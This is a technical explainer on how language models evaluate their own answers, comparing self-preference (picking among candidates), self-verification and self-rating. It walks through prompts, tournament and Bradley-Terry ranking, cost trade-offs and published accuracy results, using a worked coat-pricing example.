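# Self-preference as a way for language models to evaluate their own answers, compared with self-verification and self-rating

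## What are the three ways a language model can judge its own answers?

A large language model continues a prompt with text. Given a different prompt, it can also evaluate text, including its own answers. This self-evaluation has two uses. A model can write several answers to a question and return only the one it judges best, or its judgments can replace the human labels and answer keys that normally guide its training. The second use is attractive for very hard problems because, as *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar et al., 2025) points out, people may not know the correct solutions and so may be unable to give feedback.

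A language model can judge its own answers in three ways. Under self-preference, it sees two or more of its answers to one question and picks the best. Under self-verification, it sees a single answer and says whether that answer is correct. Under self-rating, it sees a single answer and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. These names are not standard. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested all three side by side but called them "tournament", "multiple choice" and "chain-of-thought score", and other papers use other names. It is therefore easier to tell which method a study used from what the model saw and had to return than from the study's title.

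### Several answers from one model

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt yields the same answer. Above zero, repeated runs can yield different answers, which a judge needs because choosing among identical answers cannot improve the result. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, sampled candidate answers at a temperature of 0.7, then set it to zero when the same model chose among them.

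An invented example will serve throughout. A shop cuts the price of an 80-dollar coat by 25%, then raises the new price by 25%. What does the coat cost now? The cut brings the price to 60 dollars, and a quarter of 60 is 15, so the correct answer is 75. Suppose that one model, sampled four times, produces these candidates:

- A: 75 dollars, with clear reasoning
- B: 80 dollars, on the theory that the two changes cancel out
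- C: 75 dollars, with muddled reasoning
- D: 70 dollars

### The same model as judge

A researcher turns the model into a judge by writing a second prompt that contains the question, one or more of the candidate answers and an instruction. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, do not change. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) gives the general form as R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), where J is the judge, C₁ to Cₙ are the candidates and R is the result, which may be a score, a ranking or a selection. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) includes the yes/no question as another form. Both surveys cover judges of any text, whereas in self-evaluation the judge is the same model that wrote the candidates.

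Software can get the judge's verdict in two ways. The simpler way is to have the judge write it out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives sample prompts for this, in which the judge explains its reasoning and ends with a line such as "Score: 8", which a program then extracts.

The pairwise prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) ends with a verdict line instead. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) note in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* that written judgments have the advantage of letting people inspect the reasons.

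The other way is to look at the probabilities of the judge's next token. In *Online Self-Preferring Language Models*, Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show a model two of its own answers, take the raw scores it assigns to the tokens "A" and "B", and convert them into probabilities that sum to 1. If the raw scores were 2.0 and 0.6, the probability of "A" would be e²·⁰ / (e²·⁰ + e⁰·⁶), or about 0.80. Unlike the letter alone, this probability distinguishes a narrow preference from a strong one. The method also works for a single answer. Song and colleagues use the probability of the token "Correct" as a score between 0 and 1.

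### What each judge sees and returns

The table applies the three methods to the coat. The verdicts are as invented as the coat itself.

| Method | What the judge sees | What it returns | Possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preference | Two or more answers together | The best one | A |
| Self-verification | One answer | Correct or incorrect | A and C correct, B and D incorrect |
| Self-rating | One answer | A score on a scale | A 9, C 6, B 3, D 2 |

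A self-preference verdict is relative. It can rank A above C although both give the right price, but it doesn't guarantee that the winner is good. If the model had produced only B and D, a judge that couldn't reject both would have to pick a wrong price. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) build a training method on such comparisons because they consider it easier to judge reliably which of two answers is better than to score one out of ten, especially for writing tasks that have no answer key.

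Self-verification gives an absolute verdict on each answer, so the judge can reject every candidate or accept several. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes a model trained to verify its own solutions. The verdict depends heavily on how much of the answer the judge sees. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) contrasts a judge that sees only the final answer with one that sees the full reasoning. On the coat question, the first judge cannot tell A from C, while the second might fail C because its reasoning is muddled.

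In self-rating, the model also judges each answer on its own, but scores it on a scale. In the best-known case, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model scores its own responses out of 5 and trains on the results. A coarse scale can hide differences in quality, and *IPO* (2025) reports that such scores are often the same for the better and the worse of two responses.

Some methods are harder to classify. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) asks the model several times whether each candidate solution is correct and records the share of "correct" verdicts. This is self-verification because each verdict is a yes or no, even though the resulting share, such as 0.75 for three out of four, looks like a rating. Likewise, a program that has the model rate four answers separately and then picks the one with the highest score uses self-rating, because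 the model never compares the answers.

The distinction matters in practice because the same model can give conflicting judgments under different methods. *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) reports that different ways of extracting a preference from the same model often disagree. Song and colleagues likewise found that their verification methods overlapped only partly.

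### What a reward does in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works. In the version that uses reinforcement learning, each sampled answer receives a number, the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the weights so that answers with high rewards become more likely. What counts is the reward relative to the others. Shafayat and colleagues give the standard formula, in which an answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward for that question:

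$$\mathcal{A}(y) = r(y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'}[r(y')]$$

Suppose A and C each earn 1 and B and D earn 0. The average is 0.5, so A and C have an advantage of +0.5, B and D have an advantage of −0.5, and the model will answer 75 more often in future. Now suppose a poor judge gives 1 to B and 0 to the rest. The average drops to 0.25, B has an advantage of +0.75, and the model becomes more likely to give B's wrong price. The calculation uses only the rewards, so it cannot correct the judge's mistake. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

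These numbers usually come from an answer key or a model trained on human preferences. Self-evaluation replaces them with the model's own judgments, which can be preferred and rejected pairs for direct preference optimization (DPO) or scores within a group of answers for group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

### The generation-verification gap

A model's verdicts are useful only if they contain something that its answers do not already contain. The generation-verification gap measures this. It is the difference between how often the model is right when it selects among n candidates and how often it is right when it answers once. Shafayat and colleagues define the two accuracies as

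$$\text{Acc}_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\big[\mathbf{1}(y = y^*)\big]$$

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{ver}}(n) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbf{1}\big(f(x, \{y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(n)}\}) = y^*\big)\big]$$

Here x is a question, y a sampled answer and y* the correct one. The function f picks one of the n candidates, **1** equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 is the average. The gap is positive when the second accuracy exceeds the first. The function f can be any selection rule, despite the word "verification". Self-preference is already such a rule, and self-verification and self-rating become one when a program keeps an accepted or top-rated answer.

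A small invented case shows the mechanics. A model answers ten questions four times each. On four questions all its answers are right, on four others (the coat among them) two of the four are right, and on the last two every answer is wrong. A single answer is then right (4 × 1 + 4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 60% of the time. The judge can make a difference only on the four mixed questions:

| Mixed questions on which the judge picks a right answer | Accuracy when selecting | Gap |
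|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | +20 points |
| 3 | 70% | +10 points |
| 2 | 60% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | −10 points |

Choosing at random would also get two out of four right on average. Even a perfect judge can score at most 80%, because two questions have no right answer to choose.

Selection needs a positive gap because, with a gap of zero, the user might as well take the first answer. For training, Song and colleagues use a slightly broader gap, the rise in average quality when the verdicts filter or reweight a model's answers. The model is then trained to imitate the filtered set. If its quality ends up within some error ε of that set's quality, it improves by at least the gap minus ε and at most the gap plus ε. With a gap of 10 points and an ε of 2, the model improves by 8 to 12 points. With a gap of zero, any change in quality comes from imitation error, which may make the model better or worse.

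Song and colleagues also caution that a higher score after training is weak evidence that the model could tell its good answers from its bad ones. The model may score higher merely because it has learned the output format a benchmark requires, without changing its underlying answers.

Language models may not be better at choosing a good answer than at producing one, though people often find it easier to recognise a good solution than to produce one. Jiang and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 and found no statistically significant advantage for choosing over answering in 54 of 56 experiments.

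### Two meanings of "self-preference"

In most of the literature, "self-preference" refers to a bias. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines it as a model favouring its own outputs over texts by other models and by people. Later work, such as *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), still uses the term this way. Zhai and colleagues, however, use "self-preferring" for the method, in which a model compares its own answers with one another. From here on, "self-preference" means the method, and "self-preference bias" means a judge's tendency to favour its own text over equally good text by others.

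Self-preference and self-preference bias differ in who wrote the candidates. Suppose a second model also answers the coat question with 75 dollars and reasoning as clear as A's. If the model that wrote A keeps choosing A over this equally good answer, it shows self-preference bias. When the same model chooses among A, B, C and D, it can't favour one for being its own, since it wrote all four. Other biases, such as a preference for long answers, can still distort the choice.

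### Majority voting and token confidence

Two other techniques get a training signal from a model's own output without asking a judge any questions. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) calls them ensemble-based and certainty-based rewards.

Majority voting, the main ensemble-based technique, counts final answers. Among the four coat candidates, 75 appears twice and 80 and 70 once each, so 75 wins. Shafayat and colleagues turn the count into a reward of 1 for every answer that agrees with the majority and 0 for the rest. A and C get the same reward, however muddled C's reasoning is, because the procedure doesn't examine reasoning. If B's mistake had been the most common answer, the reward would have gone to 80, a failure *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) describes. Voting also requires answers that can match, so it can't choose among four short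 stories, though a judge can still compare them.

Token confidence measures how concentrated the model's probabilities were on particular tokens as it wrote. One version, self-certainty, measures how far each next-token distribution is from uniform, where every token is equally likely, and averages this distance over the answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes such rewards as computed from the model's predictive state without a reference answer. In a related method, van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025) rank candidates by the model's confidence in each final answer and fine-tune on the ranking.

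Token confidence and a verdict read from token probabilities both produce a probability, but they take it from different tokens. Zhai and colleagues ask the model which answer is better and read the probability of "A" as the reply. Token confidence uses the probabilities of the tokens in the answer itself, without a second prompt asking the model to reconsider, so B scores well if the model gave "80 dollars" a high probability when writing it.

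Broader terms can obscure the differences between these three methods. Pan and colleagues define "self-reward" as feedback from the model itself, which includes majority voting and confidence as well as explicit scoring. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, define "self-improvement" broadly enough to include judging by a separate teacher model. A gain reported under either term may therefore not come from a model judging its own answers.

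## How does a model choose among its own answers?

A language model needs ordinary software to compare its answers. A program samples the answers, puts them into a prompt, sends the prompt to the same model and reads the reply. With more than two answers, the program may repeat the comparison many times and combine the results. The order of the answers in the prompt, how the program handles ties, and other details can change which answer wins.

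### Preparing the candidates

The program first samples n answers to the same question at a temperature above zero. Researchers commonly use between 8 and 20.

The model then removes duplicates. For a mathematics problem it can compare final answers, and for code it can compare programs after stripping out comments and spacing. In *CAPS*, Lin, Xing and colleagues (2026) sampled 16 candidates per problem. On 43% to 65% of the problems, depending on the model and the benchmark, all 16 gave the same final answer, so choosing among them could not change the result. Duplicates also waste samples. In *DUEL-EVOLVE*, Karlekar, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a model write competition programs in batches. Duplicates sometimes made up half a batch, so the researchers raised the temperature to 1.2 to get more variety.

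Duplicates can also split an answer's probability across several labels when the program reads the choice from label probabilities. Suppose the judge sees all four coat answers and gives B a probability of 0.35, A and C 0.30 each, and D 0.05. The program picks B, although A and C are both 75 dollars and have a combined probability of 0.60. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* (2023) calls this "probability dispersion". Merging A and C into one candidate should prevent it.

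But merging discards the number of candidates that agreed, which majority voting uses. Lin and colleagues discard it on purpose, so that a mistake can't win just because many candidates made it, and keep the count only for arranging the first pairings and breaking ties. Merging by final answer also hides differences in reasoning. In the coat example, it would leave a single candidate for 75 dollars, and a program that keeps the longest duplicate, as theirs does, might keep the muddled C and drop A. The example therefore keeps all four candidates.

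Finally, the program shuffles the candidates and labels them. Judges can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, and shuffling at least stops the same candidate from benefiting every time. Short labels such as 1 and 2 let the judge reply with a single token.

### Wording the question

A prompt for a pairwise comparison can be very simple:

> Here are a question and two answers to it.
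>
> Question: [the coat question]
>
> Answer 1: [one candidate, in full]
>
> Answer 2: [another candidate, in full]
>
> Check the reasoning and the result of each answer. Which answer is better? End your reply with "1", "2" or "tie".

For a listwise choice, the program includes all the candidates at once:

> Here are a question and four answers to it, numbered 1 to 4.
>
> [the coat question and the four candidates]
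>
> Check each answer, then end your reply with the number of the best one. If none of them is correct, end with "0".

The prompt's wording defines what "better" means. On mathematics problems, Karlekar and colleagues ask for the candidate with the most convincing reasoning and final answer, which may not be the correct one. Their much stricter prompt for code has the judge check first whether each program runs and reads its input properly, then whether it is fast enough, and only then whether its output is right. In *OpenDeepThink*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) ask which of two programs a competition website would be more likely to accept.

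*Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (Guan and Du, 2026) includes a "no preference" reply because two answers can be equally right or equally wrong, and forcing a choice between them would add noise.

The "0" in the listwise prompt also lets the judge reject all the candidates, as it should if the model had produced only B and D. The program can then sample again or return no answer. *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models* adds "None of the above" to the list for this reason in its "Sample and Select" method. This gives self-preference some of self-verification's ability to reject answers, though a "0" rejects the whole list and doesn't judge each answer separately.

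If the program takes the label from the judge's written text, it needs a rule for replies without a label. Zhou and colleagues retry once and record a tie if that fails. If the program reads probabilities instead, the prompt should request only the label, so that the label is the next token. The program can then compare the probabilities of "1", "2", "3", "4" and "0", and average them over several shuffles of the list to reduce the effect of position.

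### Asking for the most consistent answer

A listwise prompt can ask for the most consistent answer rather than the best one. In universal self-consistency, the program puts all the candidates into one prompt that ends with "Select the most consistent response based on majority consensus." Chen, Aksitov and colleagues developed this method in *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) to extend majority voting to answers that don't match word for word. One of their examples asks where people drink less coffee than in Mexico. Each candidate gives a different list of several countries, so a program that counts identical answers finds no majority. The model instead picks the list whose countries recur most often in the others.

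Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the most consistent response isn't necessarily the best one. On the coat question, 75 dollars is the most common price, so a judge looking for consistency should pick A or C, but it has no reason to favor A for its clear reasoning. If the model had instead made B's mistake three times and given A's answer once, the most common price would be 80 dollars, but a judge looking for the best answer could still pick A.

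They chose consistency because they expected it to be easier to judge than correctness. As evidence, they report that the model's choice matched the majority vote more often than it was correct. This is weak evidence, because even a random pick will usually match the majority when most candidates agree.

The method nevertheless worked about as well as majority voting. With eight candidates from Google's PaLM 2-L, it scored 90.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 90.4% for majority voting and 85.7% for a single answer at temperature zero. On the harder MATH benchmark, the scores were 37.4%, 37.9% and 30.8%. A perfect selector would have scored 57.2% on MATH with the same candidates, so both methods often failed to choose a correct answer when one was available.

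Its main advantage is that it works on tasks where matching answers can't be counted. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of answers that an automatic grader rated truthful rose from 62.1% to 67.7%. Changing the criterion can help further. When Chen and colleagues asked for the most detailed summary of a government report instead of the most consistent one, the chosen summaries overlapped more with expert-written ones.

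Longer lists are harder for the model to judge. When Chen and colleagues increased the number of candidates from 8 to 16, accuracy on GSM8K fell, and they suggest that the model had trouble with the longer prompt or with counting. The strength of the model also matters. In *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, Oh and Lee (2025) tested the method with ten candidates on six short-answer benchmarks. It averaged 67.7% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, compared with 72.2% for majority voting, but nearly matched majority voting with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, at 82.5% against 82.7%.

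Oh and Lee also note that the judge sometimes chooses a more accurate answer over the majority one. A model asked to judge agreement may therefore be judging quality as well.

### Comparing each pair in both orders

Comparing answers two at a time keeps the prompts short and makes the effect of position easy to check. The program asks the judge about each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. If the judge picks the same answer both times, that answer wins. If it picks the same position both times, the order probably decided the outcome.

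After such a disagreement, Guan and Du pick one of the two candidates at random, while Karlekar and colleagues discard the comparison. A third option is to count the comparison as a tie and give each candidate half a win. Zhou and colleagues make fewer calls by asking about each pair only once, in a random order. This spreads the effect of position evenly over the candidates but doesn't show which verdicts depended on position.

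Four coat answers form six pairs, so asking in both orders takes 12 calls. Suppose A beats B, C and D in both orders, and B and C each beat D in both orders. B against C is harder for the judge, because B is tidy but wrong and C is muddled but right, and it picks whichever answer comes first. Counting that pair as a tie gives this table, in which each row shows one candidate's results:

| Candidate | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | Total wins | Win rate |
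|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (75 dollars, clear) | – | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B (80 dollars) | 0 | – | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| C (75 dollars, muddled) | 0 | 0.5 | – | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| D (70 dollars) | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

The program returns A. The win rates also give a ranking, but they put a wrong answer, B, level with a right one, C.

### Turning comparisons into a ranking

The coat table records a full round robin, in which every candidate is compared with every other. Ranking candidates by number of wins is called Copeland's rule, after the mathematician Arthur Copeland, who described it in 1951.

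*Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) proves that this rule picks an acceptable answer if at least one candidate is acceptable and the judge prefers every acceptable candidate to every unacceptable one. Suppose b candidates are unacceptable. An acceptable candidate beats all of them, so it has at least b wins. An unacceptable candidate can beat only the other unacceptable ones, so it has at most b − 1 wins. The candidate with the most wins must therefore be acceptable. The judge didn't meet this condition on the coat question, since it failed to prefer C to B. A still won because the failure didn't involve A.

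A knockout needs fewer matches because the loser of each one drops out. Finding a winner among n candidates takes n − 1 matches. If A meets B and C meets D in the first round, A and C advance, and A wins the final. If A meets C first instead, A faces B in the final. A knockout therefore identifies a winner but gives little information about the order of the rest.

If the judge always prefers an acceptable answer to an unacceptable one, a knockout also returns an acceptable answer, because an acceptable answer can lose only to another acceptable one. But if the judge wrongly rejects a candidate, that candidate is eliminated from a knockout, whereas in a round robin it loses only one comparison.

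How much this matters depends on how many of the candidates are correct. Guan and Du redrew the knockout bracket at random five times for each problem, and their results changed little. Most of their problems had several correct candidates, so losing one did little harm. But in most of their experiments, one model wrote the answers and another judged them, and a vote over five criteria decided each match. A single verdict from the model that wrote the answers may be less stable.

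The Bradley-Terry model, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952, takes a different approach. It assigns each candidate i a score sᵢ and assumes that the probability of i beating j depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}$$

Equal scores give each candidate a 50% chance of winning, and a lead of 1.4 gives the stronger one about 80%. The program finds the scores that make the observed results most probable. The best-fitting score for an unbeaten candidate such as A would be infinite, so programs usually penalize large scores slightly.

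When the program compares every pair, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the coat answers in the same order as the win rates do. The model becomes useful when each answer is compared with only some of the others. Suppose the program compares only four of the six pairs, A with B, B with C, C with D and A with D, with the same results as before. C's win rate is now 0.75 and B's is 0.25, but only because C was compared with the weak D and B with the strong A. With the penalty that Zhou and colleagues use, the Bradley-Terry scores are about 3.3 for A, 0.06 for C, −0.06 for B and −3.3 for D. These scores give C a 53% chance of beating B, which is close to the tie in their direct comparison.

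Zhou and colleagues prefer Bradley-Terry scores to raw win rates because of this correction. They sample 20 candidate answers and, in the early rounds, compare each with only four others chosen at random.

The model assumes that all the candidates fit on one scale, so it can't represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Such cycles seem to be uncommon. In Guan and Du's experiments, individual judges gave consistent orderings for 89% to 98% of sets of three candidates.

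### Duel-Evolve

Karlekar and colleagues built Duel-Evolve, a search method in which the same model writes candidate answers and compares them in pairs. The model judges each pair in both orders. The program discards conflicting verdicts, fits Bradley-Terry scores to the rest, and estimates how uncertain each score is.

The uncertainty determines which pairs the judge sees next. For every candidate, the program draws a random number from the range in which its true score probably lies, then pairs the candidates with the highest draws. This technique, called Thompson sampling, gives more comparisons to candidates with high or very uncertain scores than to clearly weak ones. The program also shows the model some of the strongest candidates with their scores and has it write improved versions, which join the pool. After many rounds, the program returns the candidate with the highest score.

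With Google's Gemma 3 4B model, accuracy on 150 multiple-choice mathematics problems rose from 57% to 90% within ten rounds. It eventually reached 94%, at least 20 points above any competing method. On 99 competition programming problems, the larger Gemma 3 27B reached 37.4%, more than 12 points above the other methods that repeatedly rewrite their answers.

Choosing among existing answers explains only part of these gains. Karlekar and colleagues also tested the same kind of pairwise selection on a fixed set of samples, without rewriting. On mathematics problems it did about as well as majority voting, so most of the improvement there came from using the comparisons to guide new answers. Selection alone was more competitive on programming problems, but there the judge could also see how each program performed on a few public tests, so its choices rested partly on evidence from outside the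 model.

### What the comparisons cost

The number of calls depends on how the program arranges the candidates. The table also lists the total number of answers the judge has to read, since long answers can take more compute than the calls themselves.

| Arrangement | Calls for n candidates | Calls for 4 | Calls for 16 | Answers read for 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate judgments | n | 4 | 16 | 16 |
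| Listwise choice | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| Knockout, one order | n − 1 | 3 | 15 | 30 |
| Round robin, one order | n(n − 1)/2 | 6 | 120 | 240 |
| Round robin, both orders | n(n − 1) | 12 | 240 | 480 |

A knockout needs one fewer call than judging each answer separately, but each call contains two answers, and asking in both orders doubles the number of calls. Guan and Du therefore estimate that their knockout processes up to about four times as many input tokens as yes/no verdicts on single answers. A knockout is also slower, because each round must wait for the one before, whereas separate judgments can all run in parallel. A round robin can also run in parallel, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of candidates.

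In a listwise choice, the model reads each answer only once. In Oh and Lee's tests with ten candidates, universal self-consistency added 7% to 18% to the time needed to generate the answers, and 8% to 20% to the memory. The prompt must fit within the text the model can process at once, which limits the number and length of the candidates.

A partial round robin saves comparisons by pairing each answer with only some of the others. To make the final choice among 20 candidates, Zhou and colleagues have the model compare each with ten others, which takes 100 comparisons instead of the 190 in a full round robin. Their whole procedure, which also rewrites answers between rounds, takes about 285 model calls and 27 minutes per problem.

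### How CAPS reduces the cost

Most comparisons in a round robin involve at least one candidate that has little chance of winning. CAPS, the method that Lin and colleagues developed, removes such candidates cheaply and saves the expensive comparisons for the strongest. With 16 candidates and no duplicates, it works as follows:

| Step | What the judge reads | Comparisons | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
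| First halving | Excerpts | 8 | 8 |
| Second halving | Full answers | 4 | 4 |
| Round robin | Full answers | 6 | 1 |

For code, an excerpt contains the beginning of the program, and for mathematics it contains the final answer with a little of the reasoning. Comparing two excerpts uses about 1,000 tokens, while comparing two full answers uses about 8,500. The 18 comparisons therefore use roughly as many tokens as 11 comparisons of full answers. V1-Infer, an earlier pairwise method that Lin and colleagues used as their baseline, makes about 48 comparisons of full answers.

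The first halving is the riskiest step, because an excerpt may not show why an answer is right. CAPS can therefore bring back one candidate that lost narrowly. This happens on 10% to 15% of problems and adds four full comparisons each time.

Lin and colleagues tested CAPS with four models on five benchmarks, always using the same model to write and judge the answers. On code, CAPS used 25.4% as many judging tokens as V1-Infer, close to the calculated estimate of 23%. On mathematics, it used 50.4% as many because the full answers were shorter, so using excerpts saved less.

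The savings didn't reduce accuracy overall. CAPS averaged 48.2% and V1-Infer 46.5%, while taking the first sampled answer averaged 37.7%. CAPS beat V1-Infer in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, but its lead comes entirely from code, where it won 10 of 12. On mathematics each method won four of eight, and every difference was a single problem on a 30-problem test.

Reading excerpts lowers accuracy slightly. When Lin and colleagues gave the judge full answers at every step, accuracy rose by 0.5 to 0.7 points on two coding benchmarks. They put the increase in computation at about fourfold, but by their formula it would take 18 full comparisons instead of 11, about 60% more.

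They also offer a way to predict when CAPS will work, which is to test on a small set of problems with known answers whether the judge is nearly as accurate with excerpts as with full answers. For example, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model judged 82.4% of pairs correctly under V1-Infer on a mathematics competition but only 73.5% under CAPS, and CAPS chose worse answers there. The two methods also use different prompts and show the judge different pairs, so the excerpts may not account for the whole gap. On one coding benchmark, the same model was more accurate under CAPS (79.0% against 69.8%), and reading less is unlikely to be the reason. The test should therefore use the same pairs for excerpts and full answers.

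## How do self-verification and self-rating work, and what do they measure that a choice does not?

In self-verification and self-rating, the model judges one answer at a time, so no answer can benefit from its position in a list. But without a second answer for comparison, the model must use its own standard for what counts as correct or what deserves an 8 out of 10.

### Asking whether an answer is correct

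A verification prompt can be as short as this:

> Here are a question and a proposed answer.
>
> Question: [the coat question]
>
> Proposed answer: [one candidate, in full]
>
> Is the proposed answer correct? Reply "True" or "False".

The program can record the word, or it can read the probabilities of the two words and compute

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{p(\text{“True”})}{p(\text{“True”}) + p(\text{“False”})}$$

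If the next token has a 0.54 probability of being "True" and a 0.06 probability of being "False", P(True) is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 0.90. The formula leaves out the other 0.40, which is the probability of tokens that don't answer the question.

Suppose a less careful judge of the coat answers than the one imagined earlier mistakenly accepts B's argument that the two changes cancel out. It gives A a P(True) of 0.92, B 0.81, C 0.64 and D 0.15. With a cut-off at 0.5, it marks A, B and C correct and D wrong. A program that keeps the probabilities returns A, which has the highest, while one that keeps only the verdicts must pick at random from A, B and C, so it returns B's wrong price a third of the time.

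### The first tests of P(True)

The method goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, working at Anthropic, had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer questions in trivia, arithmetic, school mathematics, programming and word prediction, then asked each model whether its answer was true.

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated, and the models gave most answers scores close to 0.5. If a judge is well calibrated, then 80% of the answers it scores 0.8, for instance, are correct. Twenty worked examples improved calibration a good deal but did less to improve the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Even so, the answers that the largest model scored above 0.5 were correct much more often than its answers in general, and this advantage grew with model size.

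Answers from smaller models were easier for models of every size to judge. A model's own mistakes can be hard for it to detect because it gave them enough probability to generate them. This becomes a serious problem when the model trains on its own verdicts.

Kadavath and colleagues also showed the model five of its own answers to a question, labelled "brainstormed ideas", and then asked whether one particular answer was true. For the third president of the United States, the list contained James Monroe, John Adams, George Washington and, twice, Thomas Jefferson, and the model had to judge Monroe. Its judgments improved markedly on the short-answer tasks, and less on mathematics and code. The model could see the alternatives, as in self-preference, but it still judged a single answer and could have rejected all five if asked about each. Part of the improvement may have come from seeing which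 answer appeared twice, much as in majority voting.

Newer models don't reliably benefit from seeing the other candidate answers when they verify one. In *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026) tested five models on three sets of questions, with and without the other candidates in the verification prompt. By their figures, including the other candidates made the model's confidence a better guide to correctness in 7 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, and a worse one in 8.

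### Reasoning first and asking repeatedly

A judge that must give its verdict immediately can't work through a calculation to check it, so the prompt can ask it to work through the answer first. This makes the probability of the final verdict less informative, because a judge that has just written "the second step is wrong" will almost certainly continue with "False". To recover a graded score, the program can run the whole check several times at a temperature above zero and average the verdicts.

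In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, write 200 solutions to each problem and check each solution up to 50 times, for up to 10,000 checks per problem. If several solutions had average scores within 0.05 of the best, the model compared them in pairs to choose one.

On one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, only one of the 200 solutions reached the correct answer, 601. Majority voting would have returned 1, the answer in 124 of the solutions. Across repeated checks, the correct solution averaged 0.98, while the solutions ending in 1 averaged 0.36. Another wrong answer averaged 0.76, so a single check would have accepted it about three times in four, and repeated checks were needed on this problem. Over 15 AIME problems, the full procedure solved eight, majority voting four and a single attempt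 one, although each figure comes from a single run.

Zhao and colleagues also found that a loose chain of reasoning, though useful for finding an answer, was harder to check than a formal proof, so they recommend having the judge rewrite the solution before checking it.

### When verification beats the answer's own likelihood

Verification requires at least one extra call per answer. The probabilities the model assigned to the answer's tokens are already available, so P(True) is worth the extra call only if it predicts correctness better than those probabilities do.

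A common measure for this is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with ties counting one half. The two answers usually come from different questions. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, compared P(True) with two versions of the answer's likelihood. One adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens, and the other averages them to avoid penalizing long answers. The five models had 1 to 8 billion parameters and chose from options that people had written instead of composing answers. The table shows some of the AUROC results.

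| Model and benchmark | Averaged likelihood | Summed likelihood | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, ARC-Challenge | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Phi-2, ARC-Challenge | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B, ARC-Challenge | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Qwen 7B, TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Phi-2, TruthfulQA | 0.59 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B, TruthfulQA | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.36 |

On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, verification clearly helped the Qwen models and Phi-2. If a program could tolerate a 10% error rate in its replies, Qwen 7B could answer 46% of the questions using P(True), 33% using summed likelihood and 1% using averaged likelihood. On TruthfulQA, summed likelihood usually did better, and TinyLlama assigned higher confidence to its wrong answers than to its right ones. Changing the opening sentence of the verification prompt raised the smaller Qwen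 model's AUROC on TruthfulQA from 0.55 to 0.62.

Phalod suggests that a model may detect a slip in its reasoning but miss a fluent falsehood. This is plausible, since a model that shares a misconception will probably judge it true when asked again. But Kapikiran and colleagues found a different pattern when models wrote their own answers. P(True) outperformed averaged likelihood for four of the five models on TruthfulQA and on MMLU, a broad set of academic questions, while averaged likelihood did better for all five on medical entrance exams. For GPT-OSS-120B, the largest of the open models, P(True) stayed close to 0.5 throughout. The comparison isn't exact, because P(True) scored a single answer at temperature zero and likelihood scored the best of four samples.

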